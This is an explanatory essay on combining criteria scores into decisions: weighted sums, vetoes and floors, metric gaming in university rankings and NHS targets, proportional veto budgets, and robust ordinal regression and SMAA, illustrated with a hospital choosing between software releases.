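A composite score can rank the wrong release first because it is missing a criterion, uses a measure that people can fake, or combines sound scores badly. Changing the aggregation rule directly fixes only the last of these problems.

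An aggregation rule works only on the scores it receives. If the hospital doesn't score safety, two releases that differ only in safety have identical scores, and every possible rule gives them the same verdict. A rule also can't distinguish a release that deserves its 100 for clarity from one whose vendor gamed the checklist to get 100, if their other scores match. The hospital needs a safety criterion in the first case and a better test or an audit in the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils test answers in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. Averaging those test scores differently would not have shown what the pupils knew.

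When P outranks Q, by contrast, the hospital already has all the information it needs and could correct the order by applying the floor. A score can therefore include every criterion and still rank options wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to an agent that cares about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising its version of their value is still catastrophic.

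### When a weighted sum can steer effort

The hospital doesn't need something other than a weighted sum to get vendors to work on safety, at least under the assumptions in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). They prove that if any monotone rule can induce a particular division of effort, some weighted sum can induce it too.

In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more scores, with constant or diminishing returns, and the agent picks the division that gives the best outcome under the rule. A rule is monotone if an agent who does no worse than another on every score always gets at least as good an outcome, and if at every point there is some score whose increase would strictly improve the outcome.

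They explain the result with the example of a student who takes a test and hands in homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. Cheating is the quickest way to raise the test score, and copying is the quickest way to raise the homework score. But if the teacher weights the two equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If every hour adds the same number of points, studying raises the grade most whenever both weights are between one third and two thirds.

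The student has no reason to study if cheating and copying can produce the same two scores in less time. Here, matching an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, so studying is faster. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour instead of 3, 24 minutes of each would be enough, and the student could use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the scores further. No monotone rule could then make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever no such replacement is possible, some choice of weights will make the student study.

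The classroom example shows an exception to the claim that a new rule can't stop faking. Changing the weights doesn't help the teacher detect copied answers, but it can remove the reason to copy when honest work raises several scores at once.

In the hospital's case, this obstacle doesn't arise, because vendors can raise the safety score only by working on safety. The safety weight divided by 4 only has to exceed the clarity weight divided by 0.5, so safety needs more than eight times the weight of clarity. It also needs more than twice the weight of accuracy and more than four times that of affordability. Weights of 0.6 for safety, 0.25 for accuracy, 0.05 for clarity and 0.1 for affordability satisfy all three conditions, and the maker of Q would then put its 20 units into safety.

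So a weighted sum is not bound to misdirect effort. But the theorem promises less than it may seem to:

- The designer has to know the costs. If the vendor finds a way to add a point of clarity for a quarter of a unit, safety needs more than sixteen times the weight of clarity. Vendors with different costs may also need different weights.
- "Induce" means only that the desired division is among the agent's best choices. If the hospital wants 12 units on safety and 8 on accuracy, it has to make them equally rewarding. With constant costs, the vendor is then just as happy to spend all 20 on accuracy.
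- The definition of a monotone rule leaves out some familiar ones. A pass mark fails it, because a small improvement far below the mark changes nothing (and pass marks invite their own kind of gaming). The minimum fails it when two scores tie for lowest, because raising either one alone has no effect.

The new weights also treat one safety point as worth 12 clarity points, while the hospital considered it worth 2. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is about directing effort, and weights that direct effort well may be wrong for choosing between finished releases.

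*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions. It studies pass-or-fail decisions, in which agents work until they are reasonably likely to pass, and allows for more general costs and agents who don't fully know the rule.

### Columbia and the U.S. News ranking

The U.S. News ranking of American universities is one of the best-known composite rankings. Columbia University rose from 18th place in 1988 to 2nd in the 2022 ranking, behind Princeton and tied with Harvard and MIT. Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the figures behind that result in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking*. One fifth of the ranking came from a survey of university leaders and the rest from numerical data that the institutions collected themselves.

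| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8%, for class size as a whole | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 students or more | (same 8%) | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with a doctorate or other terminal degree | 3% | 100% | at most about 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |

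Thaddeus estimated class sizes from the enrolments in Columbia's public directory of classes. His estimates are ranges because the directory doesn't show which graduate courses had undergraduates in them. He took the figure for full-time faculty from Columbia's return to the federal government, which listed 1,662 part-time members outside medicine. Columbia had told U.S. News there were 173. He also found that its stated spending on instruction included a substantial part of the $1.2 billion a year that its medical centre spent on patient care.

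Columbia later admitted to providing faulty data, and U.S. News dropped it to 18th, according to The Hill's *The scandal facing college ranking lists, explained*. The 16-place drop is a poor measure of how much the faulty data had helped, because the new rank wasn't based on corrected figures from Columbia. The university had missed the deadline for new figures because it was still reviewing its processes. According to The Daily Beast's *Columbia University tumbles down US News and World Reports rankings*, U.S. News instead used federal data, its own survey and, where it had no outside source, what it called "assigned competitive set values". Thaddeus also criticized the new rank, and in Fortune's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky high value* (2022) he calls it ridiculous to conclude that Columbia was "worse than Cornell but better than Berkeley".

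All the discrepancies in the table favoured Columbia, though this doesn't establish that anyone intended to deceive. Of the three faults, this is unreliable measures, and a better formula wouldn't have fixed it because it would have combined the same wrong numbers. The vendor's arithmetic applies only as a trivial case, because entering a higher number on a form takes no more effort than entering a lower one, whatever the criterion's weight. That may be why the widest gap listed is in a criterion worth only 1%.

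A ranking can also mislead when every figure is true. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how law schools responded to another U.S. News ranking, which published its weights, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for placing graduates in jobs. Some schools cut full-time places to raise their students' median grades and test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates. Neither change made the graduates better lawyers, but an audit would have confirmed the figures.

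### Hidden and random weights

U.S. News reacted to this kind of behaviour by announcing that it would be less open about its methods. Ederer and colleagues trace this approach to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't predict the examination.

Keeping the formula secret is a weak defence on its own if people can guess what raises the score. Thaddeus notes that U.S. News did not reveal how it weighted the five bands of class size, but everybody knew that small classes scored better. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that people tend to learn about a secret rule from the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders.

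Ederer and colleagues analyse a more careful version, in which the principal announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random after the agent has done the work. The principal wants two tasks done, but only the agent knows which is easier for him. With published weights, the principal can get an agent to work on both only by paying more for the task that agent finds harder. But an agent with the opposite strengths would choose the same contract and do only the well-paid task, which he finds easier. They prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

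Random weights can help because they give a risk-averse agent a reason to do some of each task, since either one may turn out to count. But the agent then bears more risk, and the principal has to pay him for it. Published weights therefore do better if the agent has no private information about how hard each task is for him, if he is not risk-averse enough to spread his effort, or if the principal doesn't value balance enough. Ederer and colleagues show that random weights do better in several special cases, such as when the agent only slightly prefers one task. They compare only linear pay schemes. If the principal could use any formula, a published non-linear contract would do better than random weights, though it might be too complicated for the agent to understand.

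The hospital's problem is far from the favourable cases. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to use the original weights or to swap those of safety and clarity. Under the original weights, a unit of effort on clarity adds 0.4 to the sum and a unit on safety adds 0.1. After the swap, clarity adds 0.8 and safety 0.05. Effort on clarity adds more in both cases, so even a very cautious vendor has no reason to move effort to safety. Random weights can change that only if one of the possible outcomes gives safety more than eight times the weight of clarity, and the hospital needs to know the vendor's costs to calculate that threshold. A vendor who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average weights, so the hospital might as well publish those averages. Hidden weights also prevent the pharmacist from objecting to a bad exchange rate between criteria.

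### Publishing several scores

The hospital could also publish more than one score. Kabra and colleagues ask how many scores an agency needs to summarise a larger set of measures without encouraging hospitals to let their performance on some of them decline. They consider two goals, and a weighted sum achieves only one of them in general.

The easier goal is that the result with the best attainable score should not be dominated. Any weighted sum with positive weights provides this modest guarantee, because a dominating result would have a higher sum. P meets this goal among the four releases because none of the others dominates it.

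The harder goal is that a drop in any underlying measure should lower at least one published score. A single weighted sum generally can't achieve this. For example, if the maker of Q lets safety fall from 70 to 65 and puts the freed effort into clarity, the sum rises from 67 to 73.

The number of scores needed depends on how the measures move together. In one of Kabra and colleagues' examples, a hospital's death rates from pneumonia and from COVID-19 always rise and fall together, so publishing either one protects both. In another, lowering the death rate from pneumonia always means using more antibiotics than necessary, so the agency has to publish both figures. If all the measures can vary freely, as the hospital's four criteria can, the agency has to publish every one of them, because no shorter list of linear scores is enough.

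The savings in the first example depend on deaths from pneumonia and COVID-19 going together, perhaps because the same good care prevents both. Rewarding hospitals for reducing only one of them may break that link, because it gives a hospital a reason to look for measures that reduce that one alone. Kabra and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the set of attainable results already includes every result a hospital might learn to achieve.

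Publishing all four scores would show the hospital that Q's safety had fallen from 70 to 65, and the hospital could refuse to pay for any change that lowered a score. But the vendor could put its original 20 units into clarity, because that wouldn't lower any score. If the hospital wants effort to go into safety, it still has to decide what an improvement in safety is worth.

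## Vetoes and the ways to write them

The hospital refuses any release that scores below 50 for safety. It can write this veto in several ways, which give different results for the same four releases.

### Four forms of veto

A floor is the simplest way to write a veto. It rejects P, accepts Q and S, and leaves R undecided. It doesn't rank the releases that pass, so the hospital needs a second rule for those, such as the weighted sum.

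A multiplicative gate builds the floor into the formula by multiplying the weighted sum by 1 if safety is at least 50 and by 0 otherwise. P's total drops from 69 to 0, while Q stays at 67 and S at 69. The gate suits anyone who has to report one number per release, but it has to be the last step, because later arithmetic can let high scores on other criteria compensate for failing the floor. Suppose two reviewers give P 30 and 55 for safety, and the hospital averages their gated totals of 0 and 79. P ends up with 39.5, while a release that both reviewers pass, with 50 for safety and 20 for everything else, totals only 32. The gate also needs a scale on which no acceptable release can total less than 0.

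A priority order ranks releases by safety and uses accuracy only to break ties. S comes first and P last, however accurate P is. But a priority order never rejects a release, so P would come first if it were the only one on offer. A milder version treats a safety score of 50 as sufficient and ranks all the releases that reach it by accuracy. This puts Q, with an accuracy of 70, ahead of S, with 60. R, with 80, comes ahead of both if its safety turns out to be adequate.

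If one release falls short of another on a criterion by more than the veto threshold, it can't be called at least as good as the other. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at 35 points for safety. P is 40 points behind Q, so P can't be called at least as good as Q, although it is better on the other three criteria. The rest of the rule determines whether Q's lead on safety is enough to call Q at least as good as P. If it isn't, the two are incomparable. The threshold doesn't reject P outright, since P has no safety shortfall against a release that scores 20. A veto can also apply to a release that meets the safety floor, since one that scores 52 can't be called at least as good as S, which scores 90.

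| Form | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 50 | fails | passes | not yet clear | passes |
| Gate at 50 | 0 | 67 | 0, or 68 to 76.4 | 69 |
| Priority order, safety first | 4th | 2nd or 3rd | 2nd or 3rd | 1st |
| Veto threshold of 35 | blocked against Q and S, and against R if R's safety is above 65 | never blocked | blocked against S if its safety is below 55 | never blocked |

*A Theoretical Look at Ordinal Classification Methods Based on Reference Sets* (Fernández, Navarro and Solares, 2021) includes an example in which a veto threshold changes the result of a comparison. A candidate scores 1, 4, 4 and 7 on four equally weighted criteria, and a reference candidate scores 4 on all of them. To call one at least as good as the other, the criteria that support the claim must carry at least 0.75 of the weight. Each candidate matches or beats the other on three criteria, so without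 a veto they would count as equally good. But the fourth criterion has a veto threshold of 3, and the reference candidate is 3 points behind on it, which is enough to trigger the veto in this example. The reference candidate therefore can't be called at least as good as the first candidate, and the first candidate wins. The first candidate is also 3 points behind on the first criterion, but that criterion has no veto.

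### When a weight can do the work of a veto

Many scoring sheets don't provide for a veto, so a designer may try to get the same effect by giving a criterion a heavy weight, but this works only under certain conditions.

Put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, let the weights add up to 1, and pass any candidate whose total is at least t. Suppose one criterion with weight w is pass-or-fail, so it scores either 1 or 0. The best possible candidate that fails it has 1 on everything else and totals 1 − w. Failure therefore always blocks a pass if and only if 1 − w < t, which is the same as

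w > 1 − t.

With any smaller weight, a candidate can fail the criterion and still pass overall by doing well enough elsewhere.

Now suppose m criteria are each meant to have a veto. Each needs a weight above 1 − t, so together they need more than m(1 − t). The weights can't add up to more than 1, so m(1 − t) < 1, or

t > 1 − 1/m.

Two vetoes need a pass mark above 0.5, and five need one above 0.8. With a pass mark of 0.85, each of the five needs a weight above 0.15, so together they take more than 0.75 of the total weight and leave less than 0.25 for all the soft preferences.

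A higher pass mark leaves more weight for the soft preferences but requires candidates to do better on them. With a pass mark of 0.9, the five vetoes could have weights of 0.11 each, leaving 0.45 for everything else. A candidate that passes all five vetoes has 0.55 and needs another 0.35, so it must average about 78% on criteria that were supposed to be optional. Any soft criterion with a weight above 0.1 also becomes a veto, because a candidate that scores 0 on it can't pass.

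A ranking has no pass mark, so vetoes instead require every candidate that passes all m veto criteria to outrank every candidate that fails at least one. If each veto criterion has weight w and all the weights sum to 1, the lowest possible score for a candidate that passes all m is mw, and the highest possible score for one that fails any is 1 − w. So w must exceed 1/(m + 1), which means that five vetoes must together have more than five sixths of the total weight.

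The hospital's case is harder still because its safety score is graded, and a release fails at 49 as well as at 0. A release with 49 for safety and 100 for everything else totals 79.6 at the hospital's weights. Rejecting it would take a pass mark of about 80, which would also reject Q, S and even R at its best. With a pass mark of 66, safety would need a weight of at least 0.68. An explicit floor rejects the release without changing the pass mark or the weights, so the weights can still serve as exchange rates.

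### Vetoes inside an additive model

A designer can also add the veto to the additive model as a separate factor. Jiménez-Martín, Sabio and Mateos (2015), in *Veto Values in Group Decision Making within MAUT*, do this for groups whose members want different limits. (MAUT is multi-attribute utility theory, the tradition of Keeney and Raiffa.) They give a candidate A the value

u(A) = [w₁u₁(x₁)d₁(x₁) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)dₙ(xₙ)] × v(A).

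The weights w and the values u are those of the ordinary additive model. The veto function v(A) multiplies the total. It is 0 if any score falls within a range the group has ruled out, and 1 otherwise. The adjustment functions d lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the credit for a score that only some members object to.

In the introductory example, a couple is buying a house, and one partner rules out anything smaller than 40 m² while the other rules out anything smaller than 60 m². The model gives a value of 0 to any house below 40 m², which both partners reject, and reduces the credit for size between 40 and 60 m². If the reduction is linear, a 50 m² house gets half the usual credit for its size. In a larger group, only the most important members' vetoes are binding, and the other members' limits shape the adjustment functions.

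Jiménez-Martín and colleagues work through a case with five decision makers, seven alternatives and four criteria scored from 0 to 100, in which the three most important members have binding vetoes. The fourth member wanted to rule out anything that scored below 25 on the second criterion. One alternative scored 17, and the model cut its credit on that criterion to a fifth instead of ruling it out. The alternative still came second in both the fourth member's own ranking and the group's, because its good scores on other criteria made up for the penalty.

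This follows from the formula because multiplying u by d for a single criterion gives another value function for that criterion. The expression inside the brackets is therefore still an additive model that allows compensation. Only v can prevent compensation. Suppose the hospital keeps its binding floor of 50, but a nurse on the panel wanted 60. At its midpoint safety score of 58, R would keep 80% of its credit for safety, and its total would fall from 71.2 to 66.6, just behind Q. R could still regain the lead with better accuracy.

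The same case shows why the definition of a floor needs to specify whether a score equal to it passes. One alternative scored 85 on the second criterion, the highest of the seven alternatives, but its total was 0 because it scored 10 on the third, where the limit was also 10. The paper first describes a limit as a score that decision makers will accept, but then counts that score as a failure.

### Small shortfalls and surplus points

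An obvious objection to a floor is that missing it by a tiny amount leads to rejection, however good the other scores are. The hospital rejects a release that scores 49 for safety and 100 on every other criterion, but accepts one that scores 50 for safety and 20 on every other criterion, and it seems unlikely that one point of safety matters that much.

Every yes-or-no rule has a cutoff somewhere. A pass mark of 65 on the weighted sum would separate 64.9 from 65 just as sharply, and a floor at least puts the cutoff on the criterion that worries the hospital. The hospital can also make the cutoff less abrupt, but the nurse's adjustment still leaves a jump. With R's other scores, a release with just over 50 for safety would total about 48, and one with 49 would total 0. To remove the jump, the hospital would have to scale the whole total, for example by a factor that rises from 0 at a safety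 score of 50 to 1 at 60.

But high scores elsewhere can then make up for weak safety between 50 and 60. That is a mistake if 55 is dangerous, but fine if the hospital's reluctance fades over that range. Outranking methods have a formula for objections that grow with the shortfall. If the tests can't distinguish 49 from 51, the hospital's problem is imprecise evidence, which a smoother rule won't fix.

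Another objection is that a floor used alone gives no credit for safety above it, so S gains nothing by scoring 90 rather than 50. The hospital already gives that credit by keeping safety in the weighted sum for releases that pass, but a maker can still raise its total by giving up safety. Suppose again that the maker of Q saves 4 units of effort for every point of safety it gives up. Letting safety fall from 70 to 50 frees 80 units, enough to raise both accuracy and clarity to 100. The new release still meets the floor of 50, and its total rises from 67 to 76 despite the loss of 20 points of safety.

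An improvement that stays below the floor earns nothing, as when P rises from 30 to 49. With 20 units of effort, P's maker could raise P only to 35, so the maker may give up on safety or look for an easier way to show a 50.

### Aiming at the pass mark

Managers' jobs in the English health service once depended on pass marks. From 2001 to 2005, the service published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services), based on a few key targets and a wider set of indicators. Managers risked dismissal for poor results. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this process "naming and shaming".

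In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared official figures from before and after the targets, and compared England with the other countries of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings. They then collected evidence of gaming from auditors, inspectors, surveys and a parliamentary committee.

| Target | Reported results | Signs of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002–03 | Inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance trusts |
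| Patients spend no more than 4 hours in the emergency department | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target |
| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody in England did by March 2003, against 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

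The ambulance figures are the clearest case. In honest records, the number of responses falls off unevenly as the minutes pass, with no spike at 8 minutes. The corrected records did have a spike there, which strongly suggests that staff had relabelled times between 8 and 9 minutes. A response that took 8 minutes and 10 seconds counted as a failure just as one that took 20 minutes did, but it was much easier to hide.

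Waits probably did get shorter, but by less than the hospitals reported. In surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research, has "no doubt" that the approach worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times. But Bevan and Hood can't say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures.

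A pass mark can also change who gets help, even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a school earns credit for each pupil who scores at least 60, and extra tuition adds 5 points. With tuition, a pupil on 57 will pass. A pupil on 30 will still fail and one on 85 would have passed anyway, so helping them earns the school no credit.

*Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) looked for this pattern in the test scores of fifth-grade pupils in Chicago after the introduction of such a system. Scores rose in the middle of the range. The academically weakest pupils did no better in maths or reading, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. Sixth-grade pupils showed related results after a reform in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of pass mark determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. They infer this from scores, not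 from records of how teachers spent their time, but it fits the incentive well. Moving the pass mark would not remove the problem, because different pupils would then be close to the mark.

Neither study tested a safety veto. The hospital's case differs from theirs because, if a safety score of 50 really is good enough, the hospital loses little when vendors stop there. Stopping at 50 does harm when more safety would be valuable or when the scores are false. The hospital can address the first problem by giving credit for safety above 50, at a rate high enough to compete with the credit for clarity, and the second by checking the scores.

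To deal with false scores, Bevan and Hood recommend proper data audits, more in-person inspection, and some uncertainty about how the monitoring will work. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on. The hospital could publish its floor of 50 but keep secret the patient cases it will use in the test. This is easier to defend than secret weights, because vendors still know what standard they have to meet.

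An audit can't help with failures that no target covers. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident records show that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Vetoes have the same limitation, as does every other aggregation rule. A floor on safety blocks only releases that fail the safety test, so a release may pass every veto and still be unfit for use because of a problem that no test measures.

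### Personal vetoes and veto budgets

The hospital could close some of these gaps by letting each reviewer reject a release for any serious reason, listed or not, but a reviewer who wants the hospital to buy S could then find a pretext for rejecting Q. If vetoes are unlimited, one reviewer can impose a favourite by rejecting every other release, and three reviewers who disagree can reject all the releases between them.

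One remedy is to ration vetoes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group should decide which options are acceptable when each member has ranked the options and marked the ones they approve of. It builds on Hervé Moulin's 1981 principle that a coalition's power to block options is proportional to its size. In the paper's basic rule, a coalition of s members out of n blocks an option if none of them approves of it and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it.

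The rule divides veto power equally among the reviewers. With three reviewers and four releases, each reviewer has a third of the total, and blocking a release takes a quarter. A pharmacist who ranks P last and disapproves of it can block it alone, but can't also block her third choice. Two reviewers who agree on the two worst releases can block both. The three together can't block all four, because the rule requires each reviewer to use slightly less than a third. Each rejection also comes from identifiable people, so others can ask them for their reasons.

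Proportional budgets can let through an option that most people oppose if the opponents disagree about which options are better. Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could flag answers as unacceptable. In 52 of those cases, the basic rule accepted an answer that fewer than half of the people approved of. Simple majority approval erred the other way in 50 cases, accepting an answer that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional budget.

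They therefore propose a rule that divides the number of objectors by the number of people who approve, rather than by the size of the whole group. If 10 people out of 100 object and 90 approve, the objectors can block up to 10/90, or 11%, of the options, which is close to their proportional share. If 40 object and 60 approve, the objectors can block up to two thirds, and half the group can block anything it disapproves of. The rule made neither mistake in any of the five datasets, as their theorems guarantee.

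But these results depend on people reporting their views truthfully. A reviewer can still rank a good release last to block it, so a budget limits the damage from dishonest vetoes but doesn't prevent them. Rationing vetoes also makes little sense for a safety standard. If three of the four releases were dangerous, a pharmacist with one veto could stop only one of them. The hospital would do better to keep its floor for safety, where anyone can check the score, and use budgets for objections that depend on a reviewer's own judgement.

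### Deciding whether a criterion deserves a veto

A criterion should have a veto only if nothing could make up for failing it. Affordability doesn't meet that condition, though the hospital may still need a price limit if its budget is fixed, because it can't exceed that budget however good the accuracy is.

People can sound firmer about this than they are, so it helps to ask what they would do if every candidate failed. The clinic that needed both an adalimumab module and a CE mark had no tool to choose from in 2020. If it would have gone without software, both requirements were vetoes. If it would have settled for a tool without the CE mark, that requirement was a strong preference, and a priority order would have described it better. (Even a genuine veto has an implied price, which is what the hospital gives up by enforcing it.)

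Whoever sets a floor also needs a reason for choosing that score. The hospital should be able to explain what goes wrong at 45 that doesn't go wrong at 50, such as a kind of dosing error its staff would not catch. If it chose 50 only because it is a round number, it has a reason to value safety but no good reason to reject a release at 49. It could use a curved value function that falls steeply at low scores, and lower the floor to a point where it is sure it would refuse any trade.

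A veto depends as much on how a criterion is measured as on the standard it sets. Before giving a criterion a veto, the hospital should ask how a vendor might raise its score from 49 to 50 without making the software any safer, and whether anyone would notice. The ambulance target would have failed this check, because trusts started the clock at different points and reported their own times. A criterion that deserves a veto in principle may still need a better measure before it gets one.

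Finally, a veto may apply to only part of a criterion. Clarity is a soft preference for the hospital, but a screen that leads nurses to read micrograms as milligrams could kill someone. A minimum overall clarity score wouldn't reliably catch this, since large type and short sentences could make up for one misleading unit. The hospital should make that error a separate veto and leave the rest of clarity in the sum.

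## Preferences when the trade-offs are not fully stated

Once the floor has ruled out P, the hospital still has to choose between Q and S, and R too if further tests show that it is safe enough. The hospital has been using weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. But suppose none of the reviewers can justify giving safety a weight of 0.4 rather than 0.3. They agree that safety matters a lot, but not on a figure. They can still draw some conclusions, because some comparisons have the same result under every set of weights they would accept.

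### Admissible weights

A set of weights is admissible if the weights are nonnegative, add up to 1, and fit the hospital's stated preferences. To compare two releases, we subtract the second's total from the first's under each admissible set, and these differences form an interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the first release has the higher total under every admissible set. If the interval includes both positive and negative numbers, the hospital's stated preferences don't determine which release has the higher total.

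S scores 20 points more than Q on safety and 10 points less on each of the other three criteria. If w is the weight on safety, the other weights add up to 1 − w, so S's total minus Q's is

20w − 10(1 − w) = 30w − 10.

S therefore wins if w is above one third, and Q wins if it is below. The reviewers don't need to agree on how to divide the remaining weight between accuracy, clarity and affordability, because the division doesn't change which of the two wins.

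| What the hospital states | Safety weight | S's total minus Q's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | −10 to 20 | incomparable |
| No criterion weighs more than safety | 0.25 to 1 | −2.5 to 20 | incomparable |
| Safety weighs at least 0.35 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.5 to 20 | S wins |
| Safety weighs at least twice as much as any other criterion | 0.4 to 1 | 2 to 20 | S wins |

"Safety matters most" sounds like a reason to buy the safest release, but it is compatible with four equal weights of 0.25, at which Q leads by 2.5 points. Putting all four criteria in order of importance wouldn't help either, since the weights could still be almost equal. A minimum of 0.35 for safety is enough, even though it leaves the other three weights almost entirely open. (Like any weight in a sum, 0.35 has a meaning only as a rate of exchange on these particular scales.)

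### Necessary and possible preference

The standard terms for these results come from *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008), which considers all the additive value functions that fit a person's stated preferences, including curved ones. A candidate a is necessarily preferred to b if a is at least as good as b under every one of these functions, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. A computer can check this by finding the smallest and largest values of U(a) − U(b), where U is a candidate's total value. The preference is necessary if the smallest difference is zero or more, and possible if the largest is. Under this definition, a safety weight of "at least one third" would make S necessarily preferred to Q, although the two would tie at exactly one third.

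Before a person states any preferences, necessary preference is the same as dominance. Each new statement that doesn't follow from earlier ones adds at least one pair to the necessary preferences and removes at least one from the possible preferences, so the two converge as the person makes more such statements.

Necessary preferences may leave some pairs of options unordered, but they are transitive, so if a is necessarily preferred to b and b to c, then a is necessarily preferred to c. Possible preferences cover every pair but needn't be transitive, so a list of them can't be read as a ranking. For example, suppose a new release scores one point less than Q on every criterion. If the hospital has stated nothing about its weights, the new release is possibly preferred to S, and S is possibly preferred to Q. But the new release can't be preferred to Q, because Q dominates it.

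Greco and colleagues ask people to compare whole candidates instead of stating weights, because they think this takes less mental effort. Suppose the reviewers remember two older releases. One scored 80 for safety and 60 on everything else, the other scored 65 for safety and 70 on everything else, and all the reviewers preferred the first. In a weighted sum, this means 15w is more than 10(1 − w), so w must be above 0.4. This puts S ahead of Q by more than 2 points.

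The conclusion depends on the weighted sum's assumption that each extra point on a criterion adds the same value. If the value of safety can follow a curve instead, nearly all the benefit of going from 65 to 80 might come between 65 and 70. Q already has 70, so S's extra safety might then be worth almost nothing. Allowing curves makes the method less likely to mislead because of a bad assumption, but the reviewers have to answer more questions before it produces any conclusion.

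Sometimes no value function fits all the answers. Greco and colleagues suggest that the person's preferences may not be additive, or that the person may have made a mistake, changed their mind or used a criterion that isn't on the list. Their method can find the smallest sets of answers whose removal makes the rest consistent, and the person then decides which set to withdraw.

A safety floor can easily cause this problem, because a weighted sum can't represent both the floor and ordinary trade-offs above it. The reviewers should therefore answer questions only about releases that meet the floor.

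R adds a second unknown. If it passes the floor, its safety is somewhere between 50 and 71. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) extends necessary and possible preference to candidates with imprecise scores. For the hospital, the cautious version is to call S necessarily preferred to R only if S wins at every admissible weighting and every safety score R might have. Without other limits on the weights, there are three cases:

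- If the safety weight is above about 0.65, S beats R even if R's safety turns out to be 71 and all the remaining weight is on clarity, where R's lead is largest.
- If the safety weight is below one third, R beats S even if R's safety is only 50.
- In between, the result depends on the other weights, the test results or both.

In the first two cases, more testing to choose between R and S may not be worth paying for, but the hospital still needs to know whether R passes the floor.

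### Counting the weightings

When two candidates are incomparable, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) shows whether most of the admissible weights favour one of them. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) describes the method. An analyst draws a large sample of admissible weights, ranks the candidates under each, and reports how often each candidate takes each place (the rank acceptability index) and how often it beats each rival (the pairwise winning index).

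Suppose the hospital has stated nothing about the weights, and the analyst treats every combination of the four as equally likely. S beats Q when the safety weight is above one third, which happens in (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the combinations. This is little evidence for Q, because the result comes mostly from the sampling method. Four weights that add up to 1 average 0.25 each, so a weight above one third is fairly rare.

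Equally reasonable ways of sampling give very different results:

| How the analyst samples the weights | Share in which S beats Q |
|---|---|
| Every combination of the four weights is equally likely | 30% |
| The same, after merging clarity and affordability into one criterion | 44% |
| Every safety weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 67% |
| Every combination in which no criterion outweighs safety is equally likely | 96% |

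In the first three rows, we know equally little about the hospital's preferences. Merging clarity and affordability doesn't change either release, and Q still leads by 10 points on the combined criterion, yet S's share rises by half. The last row adds the statement that safety matters most, which gives S an overwhelming share. But the hospital might still want equal weights, in which case it should buy Q.

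None of these figures is the probability that S is the better release, though the SMAA literature encourages that reading. For example, *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) defines the rank acceptability index as the probability that a candidate takes a given place. That is correct inside the model, where the analyst draws the weights at random, but the hospital's actual weights are not random. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) more safely describes the index as a measure of the variety of parameters that give a candidate a certain rank.

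The share can be a real probability if the distribution comes from data. If someone had surveyed many hospitals about their weights, the analyst could estimate the chance that a randomly chosen hospital would prefer S, but that estimate wouldn't determine what this hospital should buy.

Arcidiacono and colleagues also object to treating all the sampled weights as equally likely. They propose finding one value function that represents the person's stated comparisons well, then giving other functions less probability the further they are from it. This uses more of what the person has said. But someone still has to choose how quickly the probability falls with distance, so the shares still depend partly on the method.

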